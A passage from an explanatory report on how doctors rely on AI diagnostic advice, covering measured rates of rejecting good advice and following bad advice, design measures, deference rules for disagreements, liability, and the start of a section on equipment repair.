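The rates may also differ between an experiment and real use. Researchers choose which cases get wrong advice, while a real AI errs more often on hard cases, where doctors are less sure and may be easier to sway. Frequent bad advice in an experiment may also lead doctors to distrust all of it. In practice, they may stop checking an AI that has been right for weeks, so s could be higher than in a trial.

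### How often people reject good advice

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six studies of more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and videos of the gut. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice. In most of the studies, the AI was about 80% accurate. When the AI disagreed with them, the clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time.

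Some of those clinicians were right to do so. To separate the two cases, Cabitza and colleagues calculated one score for rejecting good advice and another for following bad advice. Their pooled score for rejecting good advice implies about two rejections for every acceptance, or an r of about one third. The other score implies that clinicians gave up about one right answer for every four or five they kept, so s is about 0.2. The paper's text and table give somewhat different pooled scores, but either set would give the hypothetical hospital an error rate of 7.5% to 8%, which is better than the doctors alone but no better than the AI alone.

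At these rates, the hospital loses about 5.3 percentage points to rejected good advice and 1.2 to induced errors. This fits the argument of *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. But across the six studies, r ranged from about 15% for radiologists reading knee MRIs to about 75% for orthopedic specialists reading spinal X-rays (only seven specialists and 12 images), so a hospital can't safely assume that either figure applies to its own staff.

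Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for "appropriate reliance", which came to 28%. This figure makes reliance look worse than it was, because when the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises. A doctor who was already certain therefore lowers the score. Tracking r and s separately is more useful.

Data from real use are harder to interpret because the AI usually shows its answer before anyone has recorded an unaided one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, read by 389 radiologists in one US hospital system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year they had it, and 12% by the second year. The researchers say they can't tell whether radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, which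 would raise r, or stopped checking, which would raise s.

### Why skepticism alone rarely helps

A doctor who disagrees with the AI doesn't know whether switching to its answer would correct an error or induce one. If the breathless man's doctor has written "heart failure" and the AI's answer is a clot, the screen looks the same in either case. Anything that only makes the doctor warier of the AI will therefore lower both the rate of corrected errors and the rate of induced ones.

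If doctors can't tell good advice from bad at all, r and s are equal. The hypothetical hospital's error rate is 9.5 − 2r, so any reduction in switching raises it. Unless a measure helps people tell good advice from bad, it will only move the error rate between the doctors' own rate and the AI's.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this trade-off with 400 online workers. Participants answered hard logic questions from a law school entrance test, then saw GPT-4o advice that the researchers had made wrong half the time. Some saw the ordinary advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted in red, or without the answer, which they had to work out from the argument. The last column below applies the hypothetical hospital's formula to each group's rates.

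| Form of advice | r | s | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.56 | 7.6% |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.44 | 6.5% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.38 | 7.6% |
| Answer left to work out | 0.58 | 0.37 | 7.1% |

Highlighting lowered s by 18 points, which would look like a success in a study of automation bias, but it also lowered r by 14 points, so the hospital would gain nothing. The table illustrates this tradeoff but doesn't predict results for doctors, because the participants were lay people solving puzzles and the s column also counts moves from one wrong answer to another.

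The plain reminder did best, but its benefit is probably not reliable. It lowered both rates when the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every day. They also found that on the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so asking doctors how sure they feel about accepting the AI's answer is a poor way to catch errors the AI induced.

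### Committing to an answer and showing confidence

Answering before seeing the AI's advice makes people more likely to keep their answer, whether it is right or wrong. The clinicians in the six pooled studies all answered first, and they rejected about two thirds of the good advice. No group saw the AI's advice first, so the studies don't show that the order caused this. The best reason to have doctors answer first is that nobody can calculate r or s without a first answer.

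A confidence figure could help doctors tell good advice from bad, provided it is lower when the AI is wrong, but often it isn't. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 lay people questions ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deception, then used confidence to decide whose answer to take. The best method was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

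Ratings from other models may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numeric rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

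That is a good result for an inexpensive measure, but catching errors would be harder in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Real errors overlap more between models, and the light may well be green on a case that all of them get wrong. Before relying on such a light, a hospital should check what color it shows on the AI-only errors from its own audit. The doctors also saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped.

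### Explanations and evidence that can be checked

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased AI models. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate and that standard explanations didn't prevent this. The result was an early setback for the many designers who had for years expected explanations to solve the problem of misplaced trust.

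An explanation can even make an AI's wrong advice more persuasive. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which heatmaps had this effect on mammogram readings. These colored overlays mark the areas of an image that influenced the AI, but even when the AI has picked out the right area, it can be wrong about what is there.

Written reasoning has worked better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

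| GPT-4 output | Gain over no AI | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five candidates, most likely first | 2.5 points | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. It may have helped compared with seeing five candidate diagnoses, but radiologists who saw only an answer followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The advantage over the plain answer therefore seems to come from accepting more good advice. Some of it also came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the plain answer. An analysis that adjusted for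 this difference still favored step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Nobody recorded the radiologists' unaided answers, so these percentages aren't r and s.

An AI's reasoning is most useful when the reader can check it against something other than the AI's own text. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, distinguishes measures that get people to consider the evidence themselves from measures that help them understand how reliable the AI is. In the case of the breathless man, the AI might tell the doctor, "His oxygen is low, his lungs were clear on examination, and nobody has ordered a clot test." The doctor can compare these three statements with the chart in less than a minute, whereas "the pattern is most consistent with a clot" gives the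 doctor nothing to check.

This kind of evidence can't help much when the AI overlooks something. The clot software studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues shows the radiologist the image where it detected a clot, so the radiologist can check that artery and reject a false alarm. When the software detects nothing, it shows a gray marker without an image. The radiologists agreed with 97% of those results. Most were presumably correct, but the software would also have shown a gray marker if it had missed a clot.

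### Several candidates, or smaller questions

In a trial by Spitzer and colleagues, showing several candidate diagnoses encouraged doctors to settle on the AI's first answer, although in theory it should discourage this. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

Xu and colleagues had somewhat better results when they showed two candidates, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right. The rise on questions the AI had got wrong was 5.3 points, which could be chance. Participants also tended to fixate on the first candidate even when the second was right. The long list that helped family doctors in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study was in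 random order. A hospital that wants candidates on the screen should probably leave them unranked and add a prompt to consider what else could explain the findings.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and passed the ones it was unsure of to a person. It then combined the answers into one. Compared with people answering whole questions alone, accuracy rose by 10 points on fact-finding and 25 on long reading passages, didn't change on spotting deception, and fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. These figures come from 122 questions across eight sets, so each is very uncertain. The gain on reading passages is also weak evidence about human judgment, since the AI passed only 0.5% of those parts to people.

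The failure on deception is more instructive than the averages. When asked whether an AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini broke the question into smaller questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behavior. An AI that starts from "heart failure" could make the same mistake with the breathless man's doctor, asking how much fluid he has retained and which drug to give but not whether he has a clot. It seems safer for the hospital to write the smaller questions in advance. For breathlessness, they might include which findings don't fit the leading diagnosis and which dangerous causes nobody has tested for.

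### Training

Planted errors still misled some doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial after the 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a shorter pilot course in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with a chatbot. It notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training is limited.

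General warnings, like disclaimers, don't tell a doctor which AI answers to doubt, but feedback on the doctor's own cases might. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), clinicians diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans in two rounds. Before the second, they learned how accurate they, the AI, and the two together had been in the first. But the researchers also stopped asking for an unaided answer in the second round, so comparing the rounds can't isolate the effect of the feedback. A hospital that tries such feedback should introduce it without other changes so that it can measure the effect.

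Practice cases also affect how much doctors trust an AI. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to make radiologists trust a product, and a vendor's demonstration with ten easy cases could do the same by accident. Practice should include cases from the hospital's own audit where only the doctor was wrong and cases where only the AI was wrong. Doctors should learn the right diagnosis after each one, so they can see where this AI tends to do better than they do and where it tends to fail. No trial has yet shown that this improves both rates, so the hospital should measure them before and after the practice.

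### How each failure shows in the logs

To calculate r and s, a hospital needs the human's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and, later, the correct diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues code the three answers, in that order, as right or wrong.

| Human first | AI | Human final | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI's advice corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Needless rejection |
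| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Induced error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The human resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | A second look found what both had missed |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The human changed a right answer for some other reason |

The first two rows give r, which is corrections divided by the sum of corrections and needless rejections. The next two give s, which is induced errors divided by the sum of induced errors and bad advice resisted. In open diagnosis, evaluators should also check whether the final answer matches the AI's, because a doctor who drops a right answer for a third diagnosis hasn't simply copied the AI. The last row gives a rough idea of how often people change right answers when the AI doesn't contradict them.

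Doctors who accept most of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, aren't telling good from bad, while those who accept few of either are ignoring it. If doctors accept right and wrong answers at similar rates, they need better evidence or another test, because trusting the AI more or less won't separate the two rates.

The hospital can monitor how doctors use the AI's advice before the correct diagnoses are known, but agreement rates alone are easy to misread. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists hovered the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who hovered over 8% of alerts and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81% of the clots the AI flagged. The first group was probably bypassing the software, while the second was probably checking it. Logs should therefore record the doctor's decision, how long it took, and whether the doctor opened the evidence.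 An acceptance within two seconds, with the evidence unopened, is a good case to review.

With 1,000 cases like those in the hypothetical hospital, r is estimated from 80 cases and s from 60, each to within about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an r of 0.3 from one of 0.6, but not to rank individual doctors, since a doctor who sees 100 cases will have about eight chances to accept a correction and six to be misled.

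## Set rules for disagreement

A deference rule settles in advance what happens when the breathless man's doctor diagnoses heart failure and the AI diagnoses a clot. Without a rule, each doctor improvises, and the outcome may depend on how many patients are waiting.

### Six possible rules

| Rule | When it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The human decides | The doctor has findings the AI lacks and can tell good advice from bad | Doctors keep their own wrong answers |
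| The AI decides | The AI had all the relevant evidence, and an audit shows it is right in most disagreements | Its errors reach the patient, and doctors put less thought into a diagnosis that won't count |
| The more confident one decides | Confidence is a good guide to accuracy on both sides | Confident errors win |
| An independent third reader decides | The third reader is more accurate than the AI on disputed cases, and the decision can wait | The third reader repeats the first doctor's mistake or sides with a colleague |
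| A further test decides | A safe, quick test separates the two diagnoses | The test is slow, risky or often wrong, or neither diagnosis is right |
| Exclude the more dangerous diagnosis first | Missing that diagnosis does far more harm than testing for it | So many patients get the test that it does more harm than the missed disease would |

Most clinics will need a combination. The choice depends mainly on how often each party is right when they disagree, which can differ greatly from how often each is right overall.

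### The 140 disagreements

In the hypothetical hospital's audit of 1,000 cases, exactly one party is right in 140. The AI is right in 80 of these (57%) and the doctor in 60, so always following the AI leaves 60 errors. If the hospital sends all 140 cases to an independent *arbiter*, a third reader who is right 90% of the time, 14 errors remain. That avoids 46 errors, or one for about every three reviews.

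| Who decides | Errors in the 140 disputed cases | Errors in all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, ignoring the AI | 80 | 95 |
| Doctor, after seeing the AI's answer | about 65 | about 80 |
| AI | 60 | 75 |
| Arbiter who is right 90% of the time | 14 | 29 |
| Arbiter who shares some of the doctor's blind spots | 43 | 58 |

The second row assumes that clinicians accept a third of the good corrections and give up a fifth of their right answers, as Cabitza and colleagues' six studies imply. The last column adds the 15 shared errors and assumes that nobody fixes them.

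Amoei and colleagues also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, but for a different reason. They argue that always deferring to one party would reduce the independence that the hospital measured in its audit. A doctor who knows that the AI's answer will stand has little reason to work hard on a first opinion.

The 90% figure is optimistic, because disputed cases are harder than average. The hospital's doctors are right in 90.5% of all cases but only 43% of the disputed ones. A colleague with similar training will probably score between those figures on the disputed cases. If the colleague is right in half of the 80 cases the first doctor got wrong and 57 of the 60 the first doctor got right, that makes 97 of 140, or 69%, as shown in the last row of the table. Using this arbiter avoids 17 errors compared with following the AI, and each error avoided takes about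 eight reviews.

An arbiter who sees both answers first is no longer independent. If the same colleague sided with the first doctor out of courtesy in half the disputes, and judged the rest as before, about 62 errors would remain, slightly more than if the hospital had just followed the AI. Arbiters who see earlier answers may also miss mistakes in them, as the radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' breast screening study usually did. The arbiter should make a diagnosis from the original findings before seeing either answer.

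The arbiter should also be free to propose a third diagnosis, because the doctor and the AI sometimes disagree when both are wrong.

Arbitration is not worthwhile when the AI is much more accurate than the available arbiters. In the PulmoFoundation trial with lung tissue slides, the image classifier was right in at least 95% of the readings where only it or the pathologist was right. To improve on the classifier, an arbitrating pathologist would have to be right more often than that on disputed slides, but pathologists working alone were right on only 83.2% of all slides. A hospital can test a third-reader rule before adopting it by giving a second doctor the disputed cases from its audit. With 140 cases, it can estimate that doctor's accuracy to within about eight percentage points.

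### How sure the doctor needs to be

Letting the more confident party decide can be unreliable, because "90% sure" may mean quite different things coming from a doctor and from a language model. Xu and colleagues' best method for choosing by confidence barely beat following the AI every time. It is safer to ask how sure the doctor was before seeing the AI's answer, and then use the audit to work out how the disagreement changes that figure.

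Suppose doctors say they are 95% sure in 1,000 cases and are right in 950 of them. In the audit, the AI was wrong in 6.6% of the cases the doctor got right, which would give 63 disagreements where the doctor is right. The AI was right in 84% of the cases the doctor got wrong, which would give 42 where the AI is right. The doctor would therefore be right in 63 of 105 disagreements, or 60%.

| Doctor's confidence before seeing the AI's answer | Chance the doctor is right if the AI disagrees and one of them is right |
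|---|---|
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 89% |

The break-even point is about 93% confidence. A doctor who was less sure than that should expect the AI to be right more often than not. This would probably surprise many doctors, since 90% feels close to certain.

The calculation assumes that doctors' stated probabilities are accurate, which the hospital can check, and that the AI's error rates don't depend on how sure the doctor is. The second assumption is probably wrong, because cases that puzzle doctors tend to be harder for AI too. So the true figures are likely to be less spread out than those in the table, and a hospital with enough cases should calculate them separately for each level of confidence.

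### When one mistake is worse than the other

An error count treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that in each of the 140 disagreements, one party names a dangerous disease and the other a milder one. The dangerous disease is present in 40 cases, and the doctor and the AI are each right in 20 of them. It is absent in the other 100, where the AI is right in 60 and the doctor in 40. The AI is still right in 80 of the 140.

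Now give each false alarm a harm of 1, and each missed dangerous disease a harm of 2, 10 or 30. The total harm under each rule is:

| Rule | A miss is 2 times as bad | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides | 100 | 260 | 660 |
| AI decides | 80 | 240 | 640 |
| Arbiter who is right 90% of the time | 18 | 50 | 130 |
| Always act on the dangerous diagnosis | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Always acting on the dangerous diagnosis produces 100 errors, the most of any rule here. But it does less harm than following the AI if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and less harm than using the excellent arbiter if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad. It also takes none of an arbiter's time, though it does require the tests.

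For the breathless man, acting on the dangerous diagnosis means testing for a clot whether the doctor or the AI thought of it. If missing a clot did 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, a scan would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a clot was above 5%. It would therefore be worthwhile even if the AI's clot warnings were right only one time in ten. But in Ly and colleagues' study, only about 1.1% of breathless heart failure patients had a clot diagnosed within 30 days. An AI that suggested a clot for all of them would be right about one time in 90, and scanning them all would do more harm than good. A hospital therefore needs to know how often each of the AI's dangerous suggestions is right, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

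A doctor can't rely on the AI's list alone to catch dangerous diseases. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview would name the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, given only what is known at triage. In the median case it listed 92% of them, not significantly more than doctors did. The test had only 18 cases, so it could easily have missed a real difference, but it gives no reason to remove a dangerous disease from the doctor's list because the AI disagrees.

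A test settles the dispute only if its result would change what the doctor does. A negative D-dimer can help rule out a clot in a low-risk patient, but many other conditions cause a positive result, especially in older people. If the AI's diagnosis still differs from the doctor's after a positive D-dimer, the patient needs the scan rather than a repeat BNP test, which would not settle the dispute.

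### Deciding who reads before anyone disagrees

Some systems avoid most disagreements by using the AI's score to decide which cases people read. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built an early one called CoDoC, which learns when an AI should defer to clinicians. It uses past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis, to find the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the AI. If a new scan's score falls within that range, a clinician reads the scan as usual. Otherwise, the AI's answer stands.

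In a test on past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. It needs only the classifier's scores, not the images, so a hospital could in principle add it to a classifier it had already bought. But nobody reads the scans on which the AI is confident, so the hospital can't tell from its own records when the AI starts making confident mistakes. CoDoC also has to relearn the range whenever the AI changes. The method needs a single score whose meaning stays the same, which a language model's list of possible diagnoses doesn't provide.

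The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious version in real breast screening, with a person reading every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

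| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An earlier analysis found that the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). This is the best evidence in medicine that an AI can decide where a second human opinion is needed, because it comes from a large randomized trial in ordinary use and the hospital saved time without finding fewer cancers.

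Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, a difference that could be chance. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might otherwise have appeared only after the two-year follow-up, or might never have caused harm. The trial also can't separate the effect of the reading rule from that of the detection help, because the AI group had both.

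Its design is harder to copy in an emergency department. Radiologists check every mammogram for the same disease, and most are normal, so a low score can safely save a lot of work, but a breathless patient could have any of dozens of conditions. A hospital could still use the general idea by assigning a second doctor in advance to the kinds of case that its audit finds both the doctor and the AI often get wrong.

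### Should the AI's answer be the default?

The case for letting the AI decide has become much stronger. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in a peer-reviewed paper in *Science* on October 22, 2026, doesn't need a finished case summary. It simulates a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient, which findings matter and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses after each result (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). Such an AI could therefore correct some errors in gathering information as well as errors in reasoning.

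On 304 difficult published cases, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On the benchmark's more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. A cheaper version of the system reached 81% on the difficult cases.

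Brodeur and colleagues used records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the information available at three moments: triage, the first examination by an emergency doctor, and admission. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI, and could rarely guess. In the final version, published in *Science* in 2026, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients at triage, compared with 55.3% for the doctor, as a table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) shows. The earlier draft, with 79 cases instead of 76, gives results for all three moments:

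| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1's lead over the better doctor was widest at triage, when the least information was available. o1 dates from December 2024, so current models would probably do better.

Leaving the decision to doctors can also waste much of an AI's accuracy. The same table includes a study of 302 difficult published cases. Doctors alone had the right diagnosis among their top ten 44.4% of the time, doctors with AI 51.7%, and the AI alone 59.1%. Doctors with AI improved only half as much as they would have by copying the AI's list.

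One objection is that these are mostly simulated cases. Editors choose published cases because they are unusual and have a known answer, while many emergency patients have something ordinary or never get a firm diagnosis. A system that excels at rare diseases could suggest too many of them in a clinic. MAI-DxO was also compared with general doctors working alone, who in practice could have called a specialist. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system and doctors will evaluate them independently. This should answer part of the objection.

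The emergency comparison is largely free of this problem, but it was small. The AI's lead of 67.1% to 55.3% comes to nine patients. A hospital also can't tell from these totals how often the AI would be right in a disagreement. The same lead could arise if exactly one party was right for 25 patients and the AI was right for 17 of them (68%), or if exactly one was right for 45 and the AI was right for 27 (60%). Either figure would favor the AI over the doctor, but an independent arbiter might be right more often than either.

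The more serious objection is that the doctor examining the patient has findings the AI lacks. The doctor can see that the breathless man is gray and sweating, that one calf is swollen, or that he answers questions only after looking at his wife. In the Boston study, the AI worked from text alone. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, also doubts that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital. His colleague Raj Manrai says the results do not support replacing doctors.

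This objection is weaker than it seems, because the doctors in the comparison were also reading the records, and doctors can write down what they see. It does mean that the treating doctor's opinion deserves more weight than those of the study's doctors when the disagreement depends on something the AI never received. The remedy is to add the finding to the record and ask the AI again in a new conversation. If the AI then changes its answer, the dispute was about missing information.

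Some objections to AI second opinions concern doctors' standing more than accuracy. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors in the autumn of 2026, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. The groups said that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. That may be true, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor is wrong. Accountability is a better argument against requiring doctors to follow the AI, because someone has to explain the decision to the patient and answer for it, and the doctor would be answering for a choice they didn't make.

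On this evidence, the AI's answer is a reasonable default for narrow tasks where the input contains nearly everything relevant and a local audit shows that the AI is usually right when it and the human disagree. Reading tissue slides may already qualify. For emergency department patients, a test or an independent arbiter still seems better than automatically following either the AI or the clinician, though this could change quickly if trials with real patients go as well as the simulations.

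### What the law encourages

Doctors may follow an AI to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which mock jurors judged invented malpractice cases. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. They did so less often when the AI had also missed the problem. The study had more than 1,300 participants and first appeared in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

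In both scenarios the AI was right, so jurors may have had good reason to ask why the radiologist ignored it. But a radiologist facing an AI warning doesn't yet know whether it is right. If disagreeing is legally dangerous, the safest course is to accept every warning or order another scan. The extra tests cost patients money and worry them, and a hospital could end up letting the AI decide even though nobody chose that rule.

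Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which gives hospitals a practical reason to keep the results of local audits. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist made the same mistake but read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Recording an independent first answer may therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient, though it requires a second reading.

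Mock jurors read a short summary and don't hear from witnesses, and Bettelheim notes that there are few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability. In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state legislation to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarizes a brief the AMA also published, which gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities. A shield would reduce the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI, but a complete one would also remove a reason for them to check it.

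Regulators mostly leave the choice of deference rule to hospitals. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 14, a hospital could make the AI's answer the default, but a rule that forbade doctors to override it would be hard to defend. The requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so hospitals should check which date now applies.

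In the United States, federal law doesn't count some decision-support software as a medical device, which exempts it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software can't analyze medical images or signals, which excludes mammogram classifiers. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the recommendation. In the revised guidance, the agency is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

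The exemption depends on what the developer intends, so a clinic's rule doesn't by itself turn a program into a device. But a clinic that always followed an exempt program would be relying on it in a way the exemption assumes professionals won't. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance tells a clinic what to do when the doctor and the AI disagree. Amoei and colleagues complain that guidance for clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it works.

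### A one-page rule for a clinic

The following rule assumes that the doctor and the AI have recorded their answers separately. A clinic should fill in the names and time limits and have a lawyer read the rule.

1. **Scope.** This rule covers the complaints and the AI version in our audit. For anything else, the AI's answer is a suggestion only.

2. **Emergencies.** If the patient is unstable, treat first. Nobody waits for the AI or a third reader.

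3. **What counts as a disagreement.** The two leading diagnoses call for different treatment or a different next test, or one party lists a dangerous disease that the other doesn't.

4. **Check the facts.** The doctor spends up to five minutes looking for a wrong or missing finding. If there is one, correct the record and ask the AI again in a new conversation, without the doctor's diagnosis.

5. **Danger first.** If either party names a disease on our list of dangerous diagnoses, and nobody has excluded it, do the safest test that can exclude it. The doctor may decline if the disease is very unlikely or the test is too risky, but must write down why. A senior doctor makes the decision when the test or the treatment could itself cause serious harm.

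6. **Otherwise, use a simple test.** If a quick and safe test would separate the two diagnoses, do it.

7. **Third reader.** If no such test exists, a clinician who hasn't seen either answer makes a diagnosis from the original findings. If it matches one of the two, that diagnosis stands for now. If it matches neither, keep all three open and arrange another examination.

8. **No third reader in time.** The treating doctor decides, after looking up how often the AI has been right in similar disagreements. The doctor tells the patient that the diagnosis is uncertain, which symptoms should bring them back, and when someone will contact them.

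9. **Exception.** For a type of case where our audit shows that the AI is right in disagreements more often than our third readers are, the AI's answer replaces steps 7 and 8. The treating doctor can still override it with a written reason.

10. **Responsibility.** The treating doctor remains responsible for the patient's care. The clinic is responsible for this rule and will support a doctor who followed it in good faith, whether or not the doctor agreed with the AI.

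## Apply the method to equipment repair

A repair shop can follow the same steps as a clinic, but it has much less research to go on. Few trials have involved working technicians. *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) found no published studies of how technicians and diagnostic systems interact when a machine has already broken down. The most useful evidence comes from one truck fleet and one IT department, and much of the rest comes from laboratory studies of students. However, a shop can often settle a disagreement by trying the cheaper repair first, which is a large advantage over a clinic.

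### A breakdown predictor in a truck fleet

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied engine repairs by several hundred technicians at a US company that makes and distributes consumer goods. They had data from about 700 of the company's heavy trucks. Each truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes on a typical day, many of them false alarms. Technicians typically look after 30 to 60 trucks each, so they can't read all the data.

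In March 2020 the company bought an AI tool that the researchers call PredictFix. It uses the readings and codes to alert technicians when a particular failure is likely, such as a coolant leak or a cracked cylinder head. The technician then decides whether to repair the truck. A technician may well see the alert before forming any view, so it is closer to a first opinion than a second one, but the technician still has to decide when to believe it.

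The tool's high-severity alerts were informative but far from conclusive. They preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and also appeared in 2.3% of the weeks when a truck didn't break down. Because trucks broke down in only about 1.7% of weeks, these figures imply that about one such alert in seven preceded a breakdown. Some of the others may also have been right, since a technician who repairs a truck in time prevents the breakdown that would have confirmed the alert.

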